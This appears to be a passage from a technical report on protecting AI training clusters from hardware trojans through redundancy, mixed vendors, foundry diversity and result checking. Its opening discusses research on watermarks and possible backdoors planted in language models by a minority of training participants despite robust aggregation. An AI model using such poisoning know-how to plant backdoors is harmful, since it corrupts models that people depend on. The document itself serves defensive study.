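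Small, consistent shifts remain a problem for language models. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studied data owners who hide a statistical watermark in their training text to prove later that a model learned from it. The server tries to remove the watermark with robust aggregation. In theory, the best aggregation rules have an error limit that doesn't grow with the number of weights, but most are too slow to achieve it on a language model. The researchers tested one that is fast enough, RandEigen, from *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025). Its computation grows almost in proportion to the number of workers and weights. None of the existing watermarks they tested stayed reliably detectable under RandEigen, but their own, designed to resemble ordinary updates, did. When 13.3 percent of the data carried that watermark, the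 probability of so strong a signal arising by chance was about one in 20 billion. The experiment shows that a minority of participants can leave a lasting mark on a language model despite a strong filter, even without coordinating, although a watermark is harmless and a useful backdoor may be harder to plant.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest training run with open participation. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that anyone could contribute. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time and then submitted an update. A validator applied some of the updates to the model and measured whether the loss fell on a small batch of data. To catch anyone who copied an update, it also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. The accepted updates were scaled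 relative to their median size, so that none could dominate, and then averaged.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9 updates. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's older Llama 2 70B. So a model of this size can train well when its updates are screened. The run is weaker evidence that screening resists attacks, because many of the rejected updates may have been faulty rather than malicious, or over the limit of 20 per round.

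Unlike the median or Krum, which need most replicas to be uncorrupted, a loss test could reject harmful updates even if every replica had the same trojan, provided the validator ran on accelerators without it. In ordinary training, one replica's gradient changes the loss very little in a single step, so the test is better suited to updates that cover many steps. It would also miss an update that plants a backdoor while lowering the loss.

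## What aircraft and defence systems show about redundancy with dissimilar parts

Recomputation and robust averaging both fail if every accelerator has the same trojan, so the owner needs a second kind of chip to compare against. Dissimilar redundancy means doing the same job on components of different design and make, then comparing the results. Aircraft makers have relied on it since the 1980s to guard against design errors. Defence researchers later adapted it to guard against trojans, but only in small prototypes so far.

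### Nine computing lanes on the Boeing 777

On a Boeing 777, computers turn the pilot's control movements into commands for surfaces such as the rudder and elevators. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three primary flight computers, each with three separate processing channels called lanes. All nine lanes calculate the same commands, and they vote in two rounds.

1. In each flight computer, one lane sends out the results while the other two repeat the calculation. If one lane gives a wrong result, the other two declare it failed.
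2. The three flight computers exchange their commands, and each adopts the middle value. If they command 4.9, 5.0 and 20 degrees, all three send out 5.0.

Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2013), citing a 1996 paper by Boeing's Y. C. Yeh, write in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* that the lanes in a flight computer run on different kinds of processor. They say the software differs too. But Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled in an online discussion, *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, that Boeing ran one source program through three different compilers, the tools that translate source code into a processor's instructions. If so, a mistake in the source code would appear in all nine lanes. Bartley calls the lanes identical, presumably because they do the same job.

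The placement of the processors would also help protect against a malicious foundry. A trojan in one type of processor would affect one lane in each flight computer, and the other two lanes could outvote it. If an attacker controlled two of the three types, the two compromised lanes in each computer could mark the healthy one as failed.

The redundancy extends beyond the computers. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) lists triple electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. If the flight computers fail, electronics that are mainly analogue can still move the control surfaces, and the pilot can work a few surfaces through mechanical controls.

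### Command and monitoring channels on Airbus aircraft

An Airbus flight-control computer has two channels. The command channel moves a control surface, and the monitoring channel checks it. If their results differ by too much, the computer disconnects itself and another one takes over. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) explains that the two channels run different software on hardware of basically the same design. A hardware trojan could therefore be in both channels.

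The primary and secondary computers have different hardware. On the A380, they use different processors (PowerPC and SHARC), specifications and tools for generating the software. The secondary computer also does less, which makes it simpler and more robust.

Using two types of computer has helped in service at least twice. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type shut down in the heat, because a batch had a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases, the other type of computer was unaffected.

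The Ariane 5 rocket lacked the protection of dissimilar parts. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp describe how its two navigation units, which had identical hardware and software, both shut down when a number grew too large for the software to handle. The backup failed moments before the active unit, and the rocket was lost.

Airbus has found it harder to keep its two types of computer different as the number of component suppliers has fallen. Two teams that choose parts separately are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones, so Airbus now has them agree to use different components.

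Boeing and Airbus designed these systems to withstand broken parts and design errors. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion per flight hour. Traverse and colleagues say the same measures also protect against malicious faults but report no tests of this.

This protection requires a lot of duplicate hardware. The A340-600 has four computers for pitch control, each with two channels, although one computer is enough to control pitch. Three would meet the safety target, and the fourth lets the aircraft take off with one already broken. The 777 is allowed to fly for up to 10 days with two failed lanes in different computers. If the example cluster copied the 777's nine lanes, its 98,304 accelerators would do the useful work of about 10,900. Accelerators are probably the largest expense in a cluster, whereas flight computers are a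 small part of an airliner's price.

### Programs that failed together

Different designs help only if they fail on different occasions. Knight and Leveson tested this with software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked independently from one specification to write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

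The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs. If program $i$ fails on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of $N$ programs fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j)$$

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would predict about 126 inputs in a million on which more than one program fails. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

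Some programmers had made the same mistake. Three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. Whenever the second program failed, the first did too. If these failures had been independent, the two programs would almost certainly never have failed together.

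Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of using several independently written programs, and some of his former students criticized the experiment for its casual programming process, small problem and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates, and that the critics hadn't tested whether their programs failed independently. An experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part, did test this and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

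Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a group of programs as failing even if each gave a different wrong answer, which a voter would detect. The two replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is right for an aircraft, but a training run can pause, so the objection is stronger for a cluster.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. At least two of their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The table shows how much voting helped in the three experiments.

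| Experiment | Programs | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three programs that vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% | about 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% | about 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.039% | 0.013% | about 3 times |

Voting was clearly worthwhile, but it helped much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. For groups of three of Knight and Leveson's programs, the measured failure rate was about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about one in a million if failures had been independent.

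These results concern accidental errors. Protection against sabotage depends on whether one attacker could reach a majority of the makers, and tests for accidental errors can't show that.

### Voting on every memory access

*SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) describes a computer for running programs on processors that may contain trojans. Its authors, who worked at Australia's defence research organisation, built a prototype with 30 processors in ten banks of three.

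1. The three processors in a bank run the same program from one shared memory.
2. Whenever they try to read or write data, a small piece of trusted logic compares the three requests. It carries out a request if at least two processors agree on it. If all three differ, it cancels the access and resets the processors.
3. At points the programmer chooses, the bank saves its working state to memory. The trusted logic disconnects it and connects another bank, chosen pseudo-randomly, which loads the state and continues.

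The voting prevents a single bad processor from changing the memory or sending data out through the normal connections. The switching limits the data each processor receives, in case it leaks data some other way, such as by radio.

Beaumont and colleagues tested the switching on a step of AES encryption that expands a 128-bit key into a longer series of keys. The program switched banks after every 32 bits, so no processor held more than 32 bits at once or received more than 32 consecutive bits. But it switched 44 times among only ten banks, so a processor that stored everything it received could collect about 140 bits on average, though these might not be enough to work out the key. They suggest letting the programmer choose the banks, so that the same processors always handle the same parts of a key.

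The trusted logic used 1,096 lookup tables, the basic building blocks of an FPGA, compared with 2,516 for a single processor. It can be this small because it only compares answers, whereas TrustGuard's Sentry repeats the processor's work. Switching made the key expansion 2.3 times slower. Voting alone didn't reduce throughput, but it used three processors to do the work of one.

In another test, the computer kept working correctly when one processor in a bank misbehaved, but the wrong access went through when two misbehaved in the same way. The design therefore needs processors that don't share a trojan, but all 30 in the prototype were identical. The memory also needs separate protection.

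The 2013 design by Beaumont and colleagues uses different commercial types of processor, which run at different speeds and need different machine code. Each processor puts its memory requests into a set of registers called a message box. The trusted logic waits until every active processor has made its request, then compares the requests. The prototype had four sets of three processors, each set with three different types, and its trusted logic used 557 lookup tables.

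The set runs only as fast as its slowest processor. That processor took 732 seconds to find all the prime numbers below 5,000 on its own and 1,436 seconds as part of a voting set. The message boxes caused most of the slowdown, while switching between sets added no noticeable time. This version required a unanimous vote, so one bad processor could stop the whole computer. The prototype shows that different designs can work together, but it still depended on one chip maker because all the processors were programmed into a single FPGA.

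### Keys that no single chip holds

If three chips vote on a calculation that involves a secret, all three have to know the secret, so voting protects the result but adds places from which the secret can leak. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a design that avoids this problem for cryptographic keys by giving each chip only a share of the key. A group of $k$ chips creates a key as follows.

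1. Each chip picks a random secret number $x_i$ and computes $Y_i = x_i G$, where $G$ is a public point on an elliptic curve. Working backwards from $Y_i$ to $x_i$ is infeasible.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its $Y_i$.
3. After receiving all the hashes, the chips reveal their $Y_i$ and check them against the hashes. This prevents a bad chip from waiting for the other values and then choosing its own so that the attacker knows the final key.
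4. The sum of the $Y_i$ is the public key. The private key is $x = \sum x_i$, which no chip ever computes.

The chips can still use the key together. Decrypting a message requires multiplying a point $C$ in the message by $x$. Each chip multiplies $C$ by its own share, and the results add up to the right answer:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i C = xC$$

Myst keeps the key secret if at least one chip in the group is uncompromised, even if the controller that passes messages between the chips is compromised. The prototype had 120 chips, and the overhead was below 1 percent for both decryption and signing. But every chip in a group has to take part, so one bad chip can stop the group. Myst can share a key with a second group, which the owner could use as a backup.

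Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the chance that a key is safe as $1 - p^k$, where $p$ is the chance that any one foundry's chips are bad. With three foundries and $p = 0.1$, the key is safe with a probability of 99.9 percent. The formula assumes that the foundries are independent. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance $c$ that a single cause, such as a compromised design tool, affects all of them. The chance of losing the key is then

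$$c + (1-c)\,p^k = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

This is about 20 times the original estimate, and adding more foundries can never bring it below 2 percent.

A cluster owner could use a device like Myst to sign firmware or protect the keys to stored copies of the model. A compromised computer with permission to use the device could still request signatures or decryptions. Myst relies on elliptic curves, so an owner moving to post-quantum algorithms would need different protocols.

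Splitting the weights themselves in this way isn't practical for training. Chips don't need to communicate to add numbers that they hold as shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two such numbers, and training consists mostly of multiplications.

### The NSA's rule of two

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, lets government departments protect classified data with commercial products if they use two independent layers of encryption. When data cross an untrusted network, one device encrypts them and a second encrypts the result. Each layer can use IPsec or MACsec. A similar rule applies to stored data. If one device leaks its key, the other layer still protects the data. Two layers are enough because, unlike voting, this method needs only one of them to work.

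The two layers originally had to come from different manufacturers. By December 2020, the NSA's *Components List* also allowed one manufacturer to supply both, as long as the products were sufficiently independent. The manufacturer has to document what the two products share, including cryptographic hardware, operating systems, software libraries and development teams. Most of the code must differ significantly, and the supply chain risk must be no greater than with two vendors. Cisco and Samsung have received approvals on this basis.

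The NSA still counts products from two manufacturers as independent without this evidence. That test is weak for an owner who distrusts foundries, because two brands can use chips from the same factory. Such an owner would do better to ask every supplier the questions the NSA asks when both products come from one manufacturer, and also where each chip was made. Two layers that both use AES would also share any mathematical weakness in AES.

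In a training cluster, the rule works best for backups and for links between sites, where neither encryption device needs access to the unencrypted data inside the other layer. For traffic between accelerators, the sending accelerator could apply the inner layer and its network card the outer one, so a network card that leaked its key would expose only ciphertext.

### What a training cluster can borrow

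A small trusted component can check much larger untrusted ones if it only has to compare their outputs. Choosing the parts together, as Airbus does, is also useful for AI clusters, because it may reveal that different parts share a component before the owner buys thousands of them.

Voting on every memory access isn't practical for AI accelerators, because they handle far too much data. Flight-control computers and similar systems need a correct command only every 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to Lala and Harper, and each command is a few numbers. In the prime-number test, the trusted logic handled about 37,000 memory accesses per second, or roughly 150 kilobytes per second at four bytes each. An H100 moves about 20 million times as much data to and from its memory. The prototype's designers hadn't optimized it, but a faster version could hardly close that gap.

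Voting once per training step is more realistic because a network card in the example cluster could send its accelerator's share of the gradient to a checker in about 20 milliseconds.

Switching between banks is less useful for training. The prototype only had to transfer a processor's registers or a few program variables. At 16 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model in training has 16 terabytes of state, or almost 8 gigabytes per accelerator. Moving that much takes about 0.16 seconds, which is acceptable if done occasionally. But if every accelerator of one make has the same trojan, each can leak its own part of the model, and an attacker can put the parts together.

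SAFER PATH's voting also requires outputs to match exactly, and outputs from different makes of accelerator rarely do. Airbus allows small differences between channels, and Boeing takes the middle of three commands, so neither needs an exact match. An aircraft can tolerate small errors because its sensors measure how it responds and the next command corrects the course. Training has no equivalent way to correct small, consistent changes to the gradients.

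Two independent kinds of accelerator can be enough for a training run, because it can pause while a trusted referee resolves any disagreement between their results. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a third result or a standby computer when two results disagree.

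## Mixing accelerator, switch and foundry suppliers in one cluster

If every accelerator in a cluster comes from one vendor, the owner has no independent results to compare theirs with, and one trojan can stop them all. Buying from a second vendor helps with both problems. But both vendors' chips then hold the weights, so a thief can steal them by compromising either vendor.

### How a second supplier changes the odds

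Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of delivering accelerators with a trojan, independently of the others. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate the real one. With one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that a trojan can leak the weights and the same chance that it can corrupt or stop the whole run. With two suppliers whose chips both hold the weights, the chance that at least one can leak them is

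$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^2 = 9.75\%$$

The chance that both are bad is $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$. As with Myst's foundries, a shared cause would raise this figure. With an equally illustrative 2 percent chance of one, the probability that both are bad becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0025 \approx 2.2\%$$

| Suppliers whose chips hold the weights | At least one bad | All bad | At least one bad, with a shared cause | All bad, with a shared cause |
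|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 16.0% | 2.0% |

Mixing suppliers therefore helps integrity (getting correct results) and availability (staying in operation) but hurts confidentiality. If a single cause could compromise all the suppliers, adding a third one increases exposure a lot and hardly lowers the chance that all of them are compromised.

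A trojan that can read the weights must still send them out of the data center. If controls on outgoing data stop nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful theft is about 1 percent with two suppliers and 0.5 percent with one. The owner should therefore put these controls in place before adding a supplier.

NIST lists a "diverse supply base" among its security controls but, according to CSF Tools' *SR-3*, doesn't include it in any of the baseline sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. An auditor who works from those baselines therefore won't ask for it.

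### A different vendor for each replica

The owner of the example cluster could build 24 of its 48 replicas from one vendor's accelerators and 24 from another's. Each replica would contain only one vendor's accelerators, so only the gradients would have to pass between the two vendors' hardware. If a trojan shuts down one vendor's accelerators, the other 24 replicas can continue training at half the speed.

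Splitting the replicas evenly between two suppliers is a problem for robust averaging, because the median and Krum need a majority of good replicas. The owner can still compare the average gradient from each half, then pause the run and call in a referee if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

With three vendors and 16 replicas each, the cluster could continue without a pause. One bad vendor's replicas would be few enough for Krum and the median to tolerate, but too many for Bulyan. Acting together, those replicas could still shift each value by about 0.9 standard deviations per step without standing out, according to Baruch and colleagues' formula.

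A simpler rule is to average each vendor's gradients separately and take the median of the three averages for each weight. If one vendor is bad, the median still lies between the two good vendors' averages. This rule works with ordinary summing within each vendor's group, but the combined gradient is about 16 percent noisier than a plain average, assuming normally distributed noise. It also fails if two or more vendors are bad. The probability of that is 0.7 percent if each vendor independently has a 5 percent chance of being bad, or 2.7 percent with the shared cause included.

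Different accelerators also work at different speeds. If one vendor's replicas take 25 percent longer to process the same amount of text, the faster replicas are idle for a fifth of every step. Giving the slower replicas less text solves this, provided the software weights each replica's gradients by the amount of text it processed.

### A second vendor that only rechecks results

The owner could instead train on one vendor's accelerators and use a small pool from another vendor for spot checks. A pool of about 983 accelerators could recheck 1 percent of the work and would cost much less than building half the cluster from a second vendor. It would not protect against a kill switch, because it is too small to take over the training.

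If the second vendor's chips are the bad ones, they can raise false alarms but can't alter the model. They can still leak it, because repeating a replica's work requires the complete weights. The risk of a leak is therefore about as high as with mixed replicas.

The main difficulty is rounding. Accelerators do most of their arithmetic in matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) notes that these circuits generally follow no numerical standard. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) finds that they differ in how many digits they keep while adding, how they round, and how they treat extremely small numbers. It concludes that software can't make different vendors' matrix circuits give identical results, so the checker has to accept differences within a set tolerance.

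One way to avoid this is to do the arithmetic outside the matrix circuits. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights whose training steps anyone can replay bit for bit on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary CPUs. The team used the RepOps library, which fixes the order of addition, and also had to standardize several other things.

- Every device multiplies and adds in two separate steps. Some chips can do both in one step, which rounds once instead of twice.
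- Every device treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple's GPUs do.
- The software computes each random number from a seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides up the work.
- The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of accelerators.

In effect, every device has to behave like the least capable one. For floating-point work, this presumably means not using the matrix circuits that provide most of a GPU's speed. The model is also tiny by frontier standards, and the supported hardware doesn't include AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

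The other way is to let the cluster train normally and have the checker reproduce the cluster's rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out how Nvidia's tensor cores round and in what order they add, then reproduces the cores' matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. This worked for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers on three GPU generations, up to Hopper. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* provides similar software for three AMD generations, up to the MI300, and tests it against the hardware on 10 million sets of random inputs.

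CPUs are too slow to repeat whole matrix multiplications, but they can recompute individual entries. Multiplying two square matrices of width 16,384 takes 8.8 trillion operations, while computing one entry of the product takes about 33,000. If a trojan alters one entry in a thousand, checking 3,000 random entries has a 95 percent chance of catching it. Imitating the accelerator's rounding adds work to each operation, but the total is still small.

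Using the cluster's CPUs as checkers is attractive because they already handle copies of the weights, so this doesn't add another supplier that could leak the model. The checker would also need to know how the training software divides up long sums. Badash and colleagues didn't test Blackwell GPUs, but *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* includes a model of the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

### Two makes of switch on parallel network planes

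In a multi-plane network, each network card divides its bandwidth among several separate networks, called planes, each with its own switches. The owner can use one maker's switches in half the planes and another maker's in the rest. If all the switches from one maker fail or begin dropping packets, the cards move the traffic to the other planes.

The cluster then has half its scale-out bandwidth. In the example cluster, exchanging gradients would take about 0.08 seconds instead of 0.04. Traffic between racks inside a replica would also slow down, which matters more because the accelerators wait for it mid-calculation.

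Mixing switch suppliers barely weakens confidentiality if the owner encrypts the traffic end to end. The rise from 5 to 9.75 percent applies only to chips that handle unencrypted weights, and these switches have no keys to decrypt the traffic. Switches are also the easiest component to mix, because scale-out switches follow common standards. Araujo and colleagues already use switch chips from both Nvidia and Broadcom. In a Broadcom presentation, *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, Vaidya (2026) shows multi-plane networks as the usual layout for scale-out traffic.

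All the network planes still pass through the network card, so a trojan in the cards could stop every plane at once. Using different makes of card in different replicas would limit the damage. The two makes of switch should also run different software, or a single bad update could disable both.

The same approach doesn't work inside a rack. Vaidya shows that chip designers differ in how their accelerators address each other's memory, order messages and encrypt them, so an Nvidia GPU can't simply join an AMD rack. Nvidia's racks also come with Nvidia's own NVLink switches.

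### A different vendor at each site

A company with several data centres could equip each one with a different vendor's accelerators and train one model across all of them. Links between sites are usually too slow to exchange gradients at every step, so the company would use low-communication training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically merges it with the others.

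*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a training method that suits mixed-supplier clusters because each group of accelerators can use its own type of hardware. The central synchronizer runs on CPUs, so different types of accelerator never have to communicate directly. The synchronizer is also a convenient place to test each group's contribution before accepting it.

Google tested the system on eight groups of TPUs from two generations, training a model with 2 billion weights. The slowest groups were naturally 18 percent slower than the fastest, and Google added random speed differences of 10 percent. When the synchronizer waited for all eight groups, the cluster did useful work only 84 percent of the time. When it waited for one group and then gave the others a short grace period, the figure rose to 100 percent, and the average score on text tests was 55.3 instead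 of 54.4. Without the grace period, the score fell to 51.4. The test shows that the method can handle chips of different speeds, but because all the chips were Google's, it doesn't show whether the method can handle differences in vendors' software and rounding.

Training across sites conflicts with limiting how much data leaves each site. The system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step. For a trillion two-byte weights, each site would send about 83 gigabytes per step. At five seconds per step, that is 133 gigabits per second, enough to carry out a terabyte of weights in one minute. A bandwidth cap can't prevent this without also restricting the training traffic, so the link should lead only to the other site, and a separate device at each end should encrypt it with keys that the accelerators never hold.

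Training a different model at each site would be simpler. Each model would then be exposed to only one accelerator vendor, and a kill switch would stop only some of the company's work. But no run would have a second vendor's results to compare with.

### Two brands from one foundry

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete with one another, but they all depend on the same Taiwanese foundry, TSMC.

| Chip | Designer | Foundry |
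|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPUs and their NVLink switches | Nvidia | TSMC |
| MI300-series GPUs | AMD | TSMC |
| TPUs | Google, with partners such as Broadcom | TSMC |
| Trainium accelerators | Amazon | TSMC |
| Tomahawk network switches | Broadcom | TSMC |
| AI5 | Tesla | TSMC and Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The memory makers' own factories |

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins these accelerators to their memory, and a trojan can enter during packaging as well.

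A shared foundry removes much of the benefit of a second vendor. Suppose each vendor's chips have a 5 percent chance of being compromised, with about 3 percent coming from the foundry and 2 percent from the designer. If two vendors use separate foundries, the chance that both are compromised is about 0.25 percent. If they share a foundry, it is about 3 percent, because a bad foundry is enough to compromise both.

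Samsung is the most likely alternative to TSMC. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Samsung has orders from or is negotiating with Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the carmaker BYD. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Samsung will make Anthropic's chip for running finished models. OpenAI has said that Samsung could also make its next processors (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*). These reports concern planned chips or don't specify which chips the orders cover, so they don't show that the owner of a training cluster has an alternative yet.

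The most definite case of one chip design going to two foundries is Tesla's AI5. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Tesla sent the design to Samsung several months after sending it to TSMC. *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* (권, 2026) reported in August that Samsung would make the chip at a new plant in Taylor, Texas, due to start production in November or December.

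AI5 isn't a standard part for frontier training, but making one design at two foundries would be very useful for checking results. If the logic is the same, chips from both foundries should round identically, so the owner could compare exact hashes without a tolerance or slower arithmetic. A mismatch would then reveal a trojan that only one foundry had inserted. Both versions would contain any trojan in the shared design, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it, and with the numbers above, the chance that both are bad would still be about 2 percent. The seller would also have to tell the owner which foundry made each chip.

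Intel isn't yet much of an alternative to TSMC. Its most advanced factories make its own PC processors, and 권 reports that most of its foundry revenue still comes from inside the company. TSMC makes even Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC had 38 percent of revenue in the foundry market, broadly defined to include packaging, compared with 6 percent for Intel and 4 percent for Samsung.

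Changing foundries can also create a new dependence. Samsung and Broadcom have agreed to work together on memory and chip manufacturing until 2030, in a deal worth up to $200 billion. An owner who chose Samsung-made accelerators with Samsung memory would depend on one company for both.

### Why unlike accelerators don't work together easily

Each vendor's communication library works only with that vendor's accelerators, so an Nvidia GPU and an AMD GPU can't ordinarily sum their gradients. General-purpose libraries such as Gloo can connect them but are slow because they copy everything through CPU memory.

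In *HetCCL*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a library that lets the network card take data directly from one vendor's accelerator and deliver it to another's. The CPU only coordinates the transfer. To compute sums, the library places the incoming numbers on a neighbouring accelerator of the same make and calls that vendor's own addition functions, which avoids writing new addition code for every chip.

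Operations that only gather data reached 86 to 98 percent of the slower vendor's normal speed, while sums reached at most 71 percent. Most of the loss for sums seems to come from the method rather than from mixing vendors, because the same method reached only 59 percent of the normal speed for sums when all the servers were Nvidia's. In the example cluster, a drop to 71 percent would lengthen the gradient exchange from 0.038 to 0.054 seconds, which is negligible in a step of several seconds. The library has no failure handling of its own for transfers between vendors, and a large cluster would need it.

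Each accelerator's share of the work also has to match its memory and speed. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) split a 32-layer model between two vendors' GPUs. The first vendor's GPUs had half as much memory, so they could hold only 8 layers and were idle 59 percent of the time while the second vendor's GPUs processed the other 24.

Meng and colleagues conclude that the pair delivered only 35 percent of its combined speed, but this seems to compare a per-GPU average with a total. On their own figures, the GPUs could do 70 and 86 trillion operations per second separately. If the first worked 41 percent of the time and the second all the time, together they delivered

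$$\frac{0.41 \times 70 + 86}{70 + 86} \approx 74\%$$

The loss is still large. The proposed remedy is to have the GPUs with little memory discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which frees memory for more layers.

### What mixed training runs have achieved

| Source | Hardware | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 chips of four makes | 100 billion weights | 77% of the makes' combined separate speeds, or 104% with a larger batch |
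| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200 and 8 AMD MI325X | 7 and 8 billion weights | 94% and 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia server |
| Wang and colleagues | One Nvidia server and one from another vendor | 8 billion weights | Steps 7.6% longer than on two Nvidia servers |

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, report the largest of these tests in *H2*. They measured how fast 256 chips of each make trained the model separately, then combined all four groups. With the original batch size, the combined cluster was 23 percent slower than the four groups' separate speeds added together. With a batch four times as large, it was slightly faster than that total, because the makes had different weaknesses. Chips with plenty of memory took the layers that need the most memory, so the faster chips no longer had to use time-consuming methods to save it. The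 gain therefore depends on how poorly each make performed on its own.

In another test with 1,408 chips of two makes, each training step took 26 percent longer with the layers divided evenly than with the best plan. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *HAPMoE* that uneven division sped up mixture-of-experts training by 4 to 78 percent, depending on the cluster. Their software finds a plan in under a minute.

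*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares training speeds on a mixed setup and on a single server. The reported speeds must be per GPU, since the mixed setup had twice as many GPUs. The AMD GPUs were slightly slower than the Nvidia ones on their own. Compared with the average of the two makes, mixing them reduced speed by only about 0.5 percent on one model and 2 percent on the other. But the test used just two servers, and the researchers report that training often hung during development and took extensive debugging.

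Differences in rounding don't seem to harm training. In a test by Hu and colleagues, the loss curves closely overlapped over 500 steps. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion weights for 300 steps on each make of chip, and the loss differed from that on an Nvidia A100 by 0.4 to 1.2 percent on average. Both tests were very short compared with a frontier run.

These three groups all connected different makes as stages of a pipeline, with each make holding some of the model's layers. Hu and Tang and their colleagues chose this because a pipeline needs only simple transfers between makes. Its effect on security is nearly the opposite of giving each vendor its own replicas. Neither vendor's chips hold the whole model, so stealing all of it requires both vendors to be bad. However, a single bad vendor can corrupt every gradient or stop every replica. With the illustrative 5 percent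 chance that each vendor is bad, the chance of a complete leak falls to 0.25 percent and the chance of sabotage rises to 9.75 percent. An owner who mainly fears theft might prefer this, though half the layers of a frontier model could still be valuable to a thief.

The published speeds are therefore weak evidence of how fast training would run in a cluster that mixes whole replicas, each built from one make of accelerator. That arrangement should be easier in some ways, because the different makes exchange data only once per step, but nobody seems to have measured it with different vendors at a comparable scale.

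### Which labs use several vendors, and what it takes to port software

Martindale describes Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Google and now Anthropic as having a "multi-chip" strategy. None of them seems to have publicly described a frontier training run that combined different vendors' accelerators. A company can instead run separate jobs on each vendor's chips, for example training on one and serving users on another. This makes it less dependent on any one supplier, but it doesn't produce a second set of results to check a training run against.

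Using two vendors for one run also means maintaining two sets of software. Much of the work goes into kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on an accelerator. A kernel tuned for one vendor's chip usually has to be rewritten for another's.

AI is reducing the work of writing kernels for different vendors' chips. *KForge* (2026) uses two AI agents, one to write kernels and one to analyse their speed. They produced working kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple hardware. On Nvidia's B200, a language model ran faster with these kernels than with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software.

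Support for other vendors still lags. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most kernel-writing agents concentrate on Nvidia. The researchers, who work at AMD, released more than 62,000 tested kernels in AMD's HIP language to help train agents for its GPUs. In *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026), an AI agent optimized a kernel for Amazon's Trainium, but with constraints added by human experts.

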